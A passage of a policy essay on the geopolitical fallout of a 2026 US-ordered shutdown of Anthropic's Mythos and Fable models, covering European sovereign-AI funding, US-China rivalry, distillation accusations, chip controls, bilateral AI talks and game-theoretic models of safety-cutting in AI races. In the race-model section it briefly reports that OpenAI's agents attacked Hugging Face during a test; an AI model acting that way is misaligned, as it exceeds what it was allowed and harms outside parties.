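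| British AI Hardware Plan, £1.1 billion | Early June | Announced before the shutdown |
| EU technology package, target of €422 billion over ten years | 3 June | Proposed before the shutdown, financing unsettled |
| Up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for one year | 19 June | Awarded to a group called EUROPA |
| EU research on AI for cyber defence, €200 million | 7 July | Comes from existing programmes |
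| EU investment in defence, cyber and AI start-ups, €100 million | 7 July | Due by the end of 2026 |

Most of this money would have existed without the shutdown. The British schemes and the EU package preceded it, and EUROPA won a competition that was already under way. As with China's 2017 AI plan, the shock mostly gave new support to existing policies.

The amounts are also small for the purpose. The Commission estimates that sovereign frontier AI will need hundreds of billions of euros, and that public money can cover only part of it. The €422 billion target is roughly that large, but it also has to pay for chip factories, cloud services and other things, and the Commission has not yet said where the money will come from. In June, Mistral was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, said Mistral had "fallen far behind" over two years, and that Europe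 lacks both the data centres and the electricity a new competitor would need (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*).

The EUROPA award shows how large the remaining gap is. The group will build an open model with 400 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that works in all 24 official EU languages. If the EU's supercomputers together equal 60,000 modern AI chips, 2.5% of them is 1,500 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, those chips would do about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. A single 100-megawatt data centre with 60,000 such chips could do the same in about nine days. The model may be very useful to a Latvian or Maltese public office, but it should not be expected to match Mythos.

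Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power and the United States more than 75%, according to Dada's *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years, or by 17 to 25% a year. Europe's share would rise only if capacity elsewhere grew more slowly than that.

Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, doubts that Europe should try to catch up. Wachter argues that if European models are only a few percentage points worse, closing the gap may not be worth the cost, and smaller, more efficient models would be enough. This is probably right for office work but less convincing for hacking, where a modest gain can take a model past a threshold, as happened on UK AISI's hardest test network.

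Sovereign AI is therefore unlikely to close the gap at the frontier in the next few years, but it could limit how much a country loses if someone cuts off its access. A government with its own data centre can download and run an open-weight model, and the best Chinese ones are only months behind the American frontier. The Commission plans to let organisations run available models on European public computers. Running an existing model costs far less than training a frontier one. But companies may stop publishing their weights, as Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen points out.

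### Seeking guarantees

Governments that do not own a model can instead seek a promise that nobody will withdraw it. In the spring India pressed Anthropic to run its Claude models inside the country, because officials did not want banks and telecom companies to depend on foreign computers (Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*). Local hosting would help Indian courts and regulators protect the data, but it might not have kept Mythos 5 running on 12 June. Similarly, the French council argues that data centres in France might help in bargaining with American officials but would not stop an American company from switching off its service.

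Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with American developers and should secure access by contract, in exchange for data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. The threats matter more than the contract, because only the US government can reliably guarantee access. In June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to cut off its customers, and no clause in a commercial agreement would have let the company refuse.

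Dada and Carney both suggest that middle powers bargain together, which Carney had proposed months before the shutdown. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines the makers of advanced chips need, South Korea makes specialised memory, and Canada, France and Norway have plenty of energy. Each country could offer American companies what it has in return for access, or threaten to withhold it. But the threat would be expensive to carry out, and the United States could retaliate against any member of the coalition. The members would also have to resist making separate deals, and in June Britain reportedly asked for an exemption of its own.

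By the end of 2026, the European Commission and ENISA are due to publish a "blueprint" that describes which European organisations should get access to advanced hacking models and how. It should include contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model. The blueprint is guidance and puts no new obligations on developers. The Commission will also look into buying access jointly with member states.

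Under the AI Act the Commission can now request access to a model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules on systemic risks. These powers are meant to let officials check whether a model is dangerous. They don't entitle a Spanish bank to use Mythos for repairs, and the Commission could not use a fine to obtain a model that American law forbade Anthropic to supply.

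Companies mostly sought backup suppliers. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software company Corridor, said American firms were rushing to sign backup contracts for foreign open-weight models (Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). Cohere, a Canadian developer, reported a "huge" number of enquiries. BNP Paribas had already expanded its partnership with Mistral in the spring to prepare for AI hacking (heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*).

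Few seem to have left American suppliers altogether. Thales and Telefónica both signed deals with Google Cloud in May, and researchers quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* say most European businesses still put performance first. That is a reasonable choice for a company that can switch models quickly. On 12 June, a firm with both OpenAI and Anthropic accounts could have kept working, though having two American suppliers would not protect it from an order that covered both.

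## How do rival powers respond to each other's AI advances?

China officially lost no access when Anthropic switched off its strongest models in June 2026, because the company doesn't offer its models there. Allied governments could lobby Washington for access, but Chinese officials had to respond to a rival's model with almost no prospect of using it. American officials had their own shock in January 2025, when a Chinese company released a model much better than most of them had expected.

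### Three surprises from China

DeepSeek's R1 caused alarm mainly because it seemed to have cost so little. According to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*, R1 and the company's earlier V3 rivalled the models behind ChatGPT with far less money and computing power. Officials had expected controls on advanced chips to keep Chinese developers well behind, but DeepSeek appeared to have succeeded without many of them. Many people called the release a Sputnik moment, according to Just Security. The achievement looked less impressive a year later, when OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. That doesn't establish how much R1 relied on copying.

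DW says China went from up to five years behind to a few months behind in "the blink of an eye". A real five-year gap could hardly close that fast, so the higher estimates were probably wrong.

American policy did not move steadily toward tighter chip controls after R1, though that would have been the obvious response. In December 2025, eleven months after R1, lawmakers left a measure to limit Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China out of the annual defence bill, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). Nvidia had lobbied hard against the measure, and its commercial argument prevailed. AMD, another American chipmaker, already had licences to ship some chips to China and was prepared to pay the US government 15% on them.

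The next surprise came on the weekend of 20 June 2026. GLM-5.2, a free, open model from the Chinese startup Z.ai (also called Zhipu), could carry out long tasks on a computer about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. This was awkward for Washington because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still switched off on the government's orders, which left Opus 4.8 as one of the best models Anthropic could still sell. But Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's best model, so GLM-5.2 didn't show that Z.ai could match Mythos.

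Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the release shook financial markets. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) notes that the model reportedly beat the most advanced OpenAI and Anthropic models on certain benchmarks. A few good benchmark results are weak evidence that two models are equal overall, but they do suggest that Moonshot was not far behind American labs.

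### How far behind is China?

When experts say that China is seven months behind, they usually mean that its best models now match the best American models from seven months ago. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article from May 2026, collects several such estimates. The later estimates in this table come from Axios, the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

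| When, in 2026 | Who | Estimated American lead |
|---|---|---|
| By early May | CAISI, testing DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| By early May | Epoch AI | About 7 months on average |
| By early May | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | 6 to 12 months |
| June | David Sacks, former White House AI adviser | 6 to 9 months |
| Summer, after Kimi K3 | Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic | 6 to 9 months |
| Summer, after Kimi K3 | Sasha Baker of OpenAI | About 6 months |
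| 26 September | President Trump | At least 12 months, perhaps 18 |

Apart from Trump's, the estimates barely changed. Chhabra said Anthropic's view had been consistent as new Chinese models came out. GLM-5.2 was compatible with that view. It caught up with Opus 4.8 within a few months of that model's release, but only on one kind of task, and nothing showed that it could match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Trump gave no source for his much larger figure, which he cited while explaining why the United States should not share its technology.

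Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index found that in March the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%. On LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the gap was 27.7 points on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. On that scale, the chance that a voter prefers the stronger model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

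where d is the gap in points. With a gap of 27.7, people would choose the American model about 54% of the time. On expert tasks the gap was 46.3 points, which raises this to about 57%.

A model with a lead this small in votes could still be seven months ahead. Most people ask chatbots questions that both models can answer, so they seldom see the difference. A hacker who needs a difficult exploit might find that only the American model can write it.

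All of these figures, including CAISI's, cover only models that outsiders can test. Alex Stamos told Axios that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume that Chinese labs have nothing better in private. American labs hold back their strongest models too.

### How China saw Mythos

Some Chinese observers heard about Mythos as early as anyone outside Glasswing. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates several of their reactions from April and finds that few doubted Anthropic's claims, even though Amodei is probably the American AI executive most openly hostile to the Chinese government. One commentator defended the decision to hold the model back. Another, at the technology outlet Founder Park, joked that Anthropic could now collect "protection money" from companies that wanted its help.

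The Founder Park article also said that Chinese developers had assumed American labs would always sell access to their best models, so rivals could study them and train their own models on the answers. If the best models stay private, companies that are behind can't copy them and may not even learn how they solve problems.

China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried more about security. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos was finding flaws. Glasswing members could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, while Chinese companies had to search without it. But when the maintainers of an open-source program repair it, users in China can download the new version as easily as users in the United States, so the analysts overstated the disadvantage when they wrote that Chinese companies could get no information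 about repairs. Chinese companies were worse off mainly with their own private software, and during the weeks when Anthropic and its partners knew of a flaw that nobody had fixed yet.

At a closed meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, someone from a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff to let China use Mythos, and they refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*, relaying a New York Times report, adds that news of the request alarmed White House officials, who thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it. They may be right, since governments often use unofficial meetings of this kind to test ideas, but the public evidence consists of one conversation and the opinion of unnamed American officials. India and the European Union were asking for much the same access in the same months, and their requests don't seem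 to have alarmed anyone in Washington.

By late summer, Chinese officials feared that the United States would use Mythos to attack Chinese networks, and they resented that Anthropic refused China even ordinary use of it, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. The fear was reasonable, because the NSA, a US spy agency, had been using Mythos since April and outsiders had no way to know what for.

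The same officials were drafting possible retaliation, such as sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. Such sanctions would hardly hurt Anthropic, which does no business in China.

Chinese companies also promised to catch up. In June, Z.ai co-founder Jie Tang told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Tang's forecast was good for Z.ai's share price, but it also roughly matched Amodei's estimate, since a lag of six to twelve months behind an April announcement ends between October 2026 and April 2027.

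### Should China close its own models?

Chinese companies had built much of their foreign following by publishing their models' weights. In June the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to a Reuters report based on three people familiar with the talks (cited in Knobloch, *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*). The limits could cover both open and closed models, including some not yet released (Nusca, 2026, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*).

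Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that the Chinese government had watched Washington control the release of Mythos and wanted the same power. The meetings took place in the same month as the American directive, which is consistent with this explanation. But China had begun to treat its AI industry as a security matter before then. In May it already required leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Ghosh's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026). Reuters could not immediately confirm the report.

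Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* points out that restricting foreign access could undermine China's offer of open models as a development tool for poorer countries. In July, weeks after the meetings, Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open model without visible interference. At a conference in Shanghai that month, President Xi Jinping praised openness but also called for early warning of risks and for AI to stay under human control.

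Four ChinaTalk writers estimated the chances of three ways Beijing might handle a Chinese model as strong as Mythos: an ordinary open release, a staged release that begins with ministries and trusted companies, and a secret model that only the state can use. Three gave the staged release at least a 45% chance, though one of them thought an open release equally likely. The fourth thought a secret model most likely, at 45%, while the others put that between 10% and 20%.

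Their reasons are more useful than their numbers. The case for restriction is that the benefits of openness to China, such as goodwill abroad, are scattered, while the harm would fall on a security service that does not want dissidents to have powerful hacking tools. The case for openness is mostly that Chinese regulators had so far let every strong model through, including Kimi K3. None of those models was as good at hacking as Mythos, so the precedent may not hold.

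### The quarrel over copying

American companies and officials say that China keeps up partly by distilling American models. A Chinese developer first trains its own model on a huge amount of text. It then sends difficult questions to a model like Claude, collects the answers and trains its model to produce similar ones. Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese users, so the developer has to disguise who is asking.

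In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took up the complaint in a memo, but argued that the abilities of distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs, might not last as American companies got better at stopping the practice (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

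The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory. It covers six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) and, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, lists the American models each one targeted. The agencies wrote that the companies had bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also described a grey market of "transfer stations", which relay requests so that the requests seem to come from permitted users (CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*). The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about all this.

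China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates the whole statement. The ministry called the accusation baseless but did not address the fake accounts. It also defended distillation as a normal technique that companies everywhere use, said that American companies "extensively distill Chinese models", and accused the United States of double standards.

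The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Baker said OpenAI distils its own models and lets customers do some of it. The charge of double standards is weaker, because Chinese companies publish their models for others to use, as the ministry pointed out. An American company that trains on them therefore doesn't need to hide it, while Chinese developers who train on Claude are breaking the terms on which Anthropic sells it. Neither government's statement settles the legal question of whether that is theft.

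It is harder to say how much distillation helps. The agencies called it the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. CyberScoop reports that the advisory cites billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, whereas developers train a frontier model on trillions of tokens, so copied answers are a tiny share of a Chinese model's training data. They may still matter a great deal, because developers use them late in training, when good examples of a difficult skill are valuable.

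Chhabra thinks the American lead would be around 18 months without distillation, so copying would save Chinese developers 9 to 12 months. Chhabra did not explain the figure, and Anthropic would benefit from a crackdown on distillation. Baker, whose company would also benefit, was more cautious and said China's talented researchers would have very capable models without it. Chhabra also said that distillation doesn't take a developer all the way to the frontier. If so, Kimi K3's best benchmark results need another explanation, such as good research at Moonshot.

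The most practical part of the advisory was probably its advice to American companies on defending themselves. In the spring, Lawfare had published doubts that the government's plans would frighten Chinese labs. By early September, the government had threatened sanctions but had not imposed them.

### Denying chips

The United States has restricted China's access to chips and chip-making machines since Trump's first term, and President Biden added many more controls. Chhabra defends the controls by arguing that Chinese developers have the talent and the electricity to lead, but that the heads of China's own labs complain about a shortage of computing power. He adds that developers who steal AI methods still need the computing power to use them.

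The controls had a large gap because a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on the same chip in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close the gap, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the department's new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November.

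This could slow Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely. If the interval went from six months to twelve, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The company would then be about three months further behind the frontier on average, even if each model were as close to it at release as before.

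American chip policy was still inconsistent. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200, its second-best class of AI chip, with a licence, although Bessent said few had ordered it because they were trying to build their own supply. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) argue that each new restriction pushes Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. DeepSeek was reportedly designing its own chip by July. But matching Nvidia's chips would be difficult, and Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind".

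### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks went badly. Geopolitechs, whose author takes part in unofficial meetings between the two countries' experts, reports that the Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI and the Chinese wanted to discuss American restrictions. Some Americans complained that the Chinese side had sent diplomats who did not engage with the dangers of frontier models. The two governments held no second round for about two years.

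On 24 April 2026, 17 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May. At that meeting, the two leaders agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Tsinghua University's security centre later cited the agreement when introducing its report comparing AI in the two countries, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

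Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, settled the details in a 12-hour session at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York on 20 September. Afterwards Bessent said he wanted a line for "constant communications" and shared procedures for dangers such as uncontrollable AI agents and terrorists using AI to make biological weapons (Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*). Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel that week in Washington. The day after Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

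The incident channel is the most concrete result, but it depends on companies reporting incidents to their governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to use it. He added that each government would first need a system that makes its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be. The Medicare breach suggests how slow this could be. A government can't pass on a warning until it receives one, and OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia, a friendly country.

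In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare how they test models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This may be difficult because, according to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts worry that joint testing would let the United States collect intelligence on Chinese companies, since a thorough test requires access to a model's weights and code. Many also doubt that an American promise would survive the next change of government in Washington.

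Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments have given different accounts of what their leaders agreed during the autumn.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel (September) | Agreed, with the next exchange "by November" | Agreed, with the next exchange "in November" |
| Name of the technology (September) | Both leaders will call it "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
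| Regulation (September) | China, like Trump, wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" | Xi wants AI "always under human control" |
| Regulation (November) | Both leaders want "moderate regulations" | The two countries should prevent security risks together |
| Military use (November) | Humans must take part in any military decision made with AI | AI should remain under human control |

The first row has the strongest support, because both governments published it in nearly the same words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side. The two rows on regulation are a good reason to be careful with Trump's reports of what Xi thinks. In September Trump said China agreed with him that AI needed no change, and in November he said China agreed that it needed moderate rules.

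The evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's television interview of 20 November. Xinhua's summary, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), mentions human control of AI in general but not weapons. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) did not find the agreement in any written statement from either side. Bessent first said it covered "any military decisions", then only "major military actions". A drone that selects and destroys a single truck on its own would break the first version but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

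### Was it surprise, or rivalry as usual?

The United States and China competed on AI while holding talks with each other. The US Commerce Department issued its chip rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures over distillation in the same statement that welcomed the dialogue.

Mythos probably helped bring about the talks. The Trump administration had shown little interest in them for more than a year, but AI was on the summit agenda within weeks of the announcement. The leaders were already going to meet, mainly over trade, so Mythos can explain only why AI was added to the agenda.

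A surprise from an American company moved Washington to negotiate. Geopolitechs suggests two reasons why this might have led to talks with Beijing. If the United States delays its strongest models for testing and China does not, Chinese companies catch up. If the United States restricts access to a hacking model and a Chinese company publishes a similar one, criminals can download the Chinese one. Both arguments would be much weaker if China were five years behind. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs.

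By contrast, the surprises from China (R1, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3) mostly strengthened the case for measures already under way. Chip controls predate all three models, and the campaign against distillation began months before GLM-5.2. Bessent's sanctions threat came soon after Kimi K3 and is more likely to have been a direct response. The November chip rule would particularly hurt Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, but it came four months after the model and during a spying controversy around Nvidia. Nvidia's board says it has no reason to think that national security or company secrets were compromised.

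Comparing China's reactions with those of American allies is a rough way to separate the effects of surprise from those of rivalry. China and the allied governments learned of Mythos at about the same time, and none of them could use it. Both China and the allies asked for access, worried about their banks and talked about building their own models, so those reactions probably came from surprise. China also reportedly drafted sanctions against American AI companies and restricted its researchers' travel, which the allies did not do. Those reactions are easier to explain by rivalry. The comparison is imperfect because China also had strong AI companies to protect and most allies did not.

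Dated drafts would be better evidence. If the Commerce Department had a draft of its November rule in June, Kimi K3 did not cause the rule. Historians have such papers for Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, but nobody outside government has them for 2026.

### Is it an arms race?

Much of what the United States and China do with AI looks nothing like the missile programmes of the 1950s, though their politicians often talk as if they were in a race. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying after Shenzhen, "Whoever wins SI wins." Private companies build the models, mostly to sell them. Chinese developers give their weights away, even to Americans, and many US businesses have come to depend on cheap Chinese models. Chinese programmers use Claude enthusiastically. The United States licenses chip sales to China, which it would never have done with missile parts for a rival. In July,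 one of ChinaTalk's writers saw no coordinated Chinese strategy to undercut the American AI industry, though he thought one might be emerging.

Chhabra answers that China has used cheap exports, heavily subsidized by the state, to drive foreign competitors out of other strategic industries, and that the Politburo has held a session specifically on AI. On this view, a free model is a way to capture a market. That may well be part of Beijing's thinking, but a dispute over such an industrial policy is a trade dispute, however serious, and calling it an arms race doesn't make it easier to understand.

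An AI model that can repair a bank's software can also be used to break into a bank, so a company that improves its product may also be improving a weapon. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to stay at the frontier. Chinese officials who fear Mythos could make the same argument for their own labs, and each country would then speed up its AI development to protect itself from the other.

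"Arms race" is therefore a fair description of AI for hacking and some military AI, but a poor one for the industry as a whole. Both countries would want better office software and medical research even if the other did not exist. The rivalry makes AI most like an arms race when a government considers slowing down. Shortly before the September summit, Trump said he was weighing tighter controls on American AI companies but didn't want to restrict them so much that "we come in second to China".

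## Does knowing a rival's capability make a race safer?

Trump worries about coming second to China, so it should matter how accurately each government knows where the other stands. The missile gap suggests that accurate knowledge would help, because the United States hurried to build missiles when it wrongly believed it was behind. But a government that learns its rival is close behind might take more risks to stay ahead. Researchers have built mathematical models to find out which effect is stronger. The models leave out most of the complexity of real governments, but they show which assumptions the answer depends on.

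### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster that harms everyone, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

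A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its enmity, which ranges from 0 to 1, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on safety gains them little.

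Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

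The race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that cuts corners may spoil a victory it would have had anyway. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when that capability is low. But a weak team wins only against another weak team, and such races are uncommon when μ is large. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever a rival is close behind, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information".

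In the model, when information is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity toward its rival, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.1, which gives a 90% chance of disaster.

Public information becomes the safer of the two when there is less enmity and μ is smaller (right-hand column). Weak teams are then common, and they gamble unless they can see that the leader is too far ahead to catch.

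The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues includes the case of a team that doesn't know its own capability. They thought AI researchers were close to that position, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers have trained many generations of models and know much more about how much extra computing power will improve them.

### When the leader can lose

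Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the best performer always wins. Research involves luck, and a team can fail to use what it knows. In their plain-language summary, they cite Soviet physicists who discovered that graphite could slow neutrons, as Enrico Fermi did in the United States, but did not apply the discovery to their nuclear programme.

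Their model has two states. Each has a capability x, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, between 0 and 1. Its performance is k = x − s. State 1 wins with probability

P₁ = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. Decisiveness is low when researchers are still searching for a way to build something, and high when they are improving a technology that already works.

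If enmity is η, state 1 can expect a payoff of

s₁·P₁ + (1 − η)·s₂·P₂

State 1 gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and nothing if there is a disaster.

Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead in capability, both states choose a safety level of 0.8, and enmity is 0.9. The laggard can catch up by cutting its safety level to 0.7.

| | m = 2 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning at equal safety | 55% | 88% |
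| Laggard's chance at equal safety | 45% | 12% |
| Laggard's chance after the cut | 50% | 50% |
| Laggard's expected payoff before the cut | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Laggard's expected payoff after the cut | 0.39 | 0.39 |

At m = 2, being less careful raises the laggard's chance of winning by only 5 percentage points. That doesn't make up for the greater danger that its own technology will fail, so it does slightly better by staying careful. At m = 20, being less careful raises its chance of winning by 38 points and more than doubles its payoff.

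The leader would then respond by cutting its own safety. At m = 20, it can restore its 88% chance of winning by cutting to 0.7, which raises its payoff from about 0.44 to 0.62. The laggard's chance of winning returns to its original level, but the chance of disaster has risen from 20% to 30%, and both states are worse off than when both were careful. They would then keep cutting safety. If the better performer always won, the leader would end up with a safety level of about 0.11.

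### Unknown, private and public information

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations.

- **Unknown:** neither state knows any capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level, and this is always at least as safe as private information.
- **Private:** each state knows only its own capability. Capable states are careful because they will probably win, and weak ones gamble.
- **Public:** each state knows both capabilities, so its choice depends on the gap. A state that is far behind has little reason to gamble, which lets the leader be careful too. If the two are close, both cut safety.

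Public information therefore makes some races safer and others more dangerous, depending on decisiveness (m). When two states are level, an extra 0.01 of performance raises a state's chance of winning by about five percentage points at m = 20 but only half a point at m = 2. So as decisiveness falls, close rivals with public information quickly lose their reason to cut corners. With private information, the winner usually has a comfortable lead that neither side can see. A moderate fall in decisiveness then hardly changes anyone's chances, so states become careful much more slowly.

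With μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, private information is more dangerous than public information when m is below 6, and public information is more dangerous above that. A race at m = 6 is already fairly decisive, because the average capability gap between two states is 0.48, and a leader with that advantage would win about 95% of the time if both were equally safe.

Even in very decisive races, secrecy may not help much. If the better performer always wins, the chance of disaster at the same values of μ and enmity is just under 50% whether information is private or public. So in this model, knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous, but only if the race is decisive, and the effect may be small even then.

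Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser can cause a disaster. As with pollution that crosses borders, states then take less care, because each bears the burden of its own precautions while the other can still cause a disaster. This scenario fits AI well, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a company doesn't have to win the race to have such an accident.

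Greater enmity never makes states more careful. Enmity can be high because two countries are old rivals or because losing would leave one at the other's mercy. By contrast, a country racing a friendly one to build a slightly better fighter jet has little reason to cut corners.

### Does the model fit real races?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases. In the missile gap case, the United States could not see that the Soviet Union was weak, so it raced. South Africa built nuclear weapons secretly from the 1970s, and its rivals did not race to match it because they didn't know how close it was. Sputnik's launch showed publicly that two capable rivals were close, and the United States sped up. Most countries without nuclear weapons can see how far behind they are and don't try to catch up.

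These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they are not a test of it. The missile gap also fits less well after 1961, when American officials knew they were far ahead. In the model, that knowledge should have made them more cautious, but they kept building missiles. The model leaves out pressure from contractors, elections and the air force, which may help explain why.

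Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest gauging it by how certain researchers are about what they need to do. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast the remaining work fairly well, and it spent heavily and worked in secret. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about language models, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. AI has advanced much faster than those experts expected, and developers now have a method that keeps working. This suggests AI has become more decisive, which weakens the case for openness.

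But the model also assumes that the first country to reach an ability gains much more than the second. If the second country gets most of the benefits a few months later, losing does it little harm, and both countries can take the time to be careful. That fits office software better than a weapon that could disable a rival's defences. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

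### Deciding when to attack

So far, a state that wants to win has had to go faster. It can also attack its rival's programme, and what it knows about the rival then affects when it attacks.

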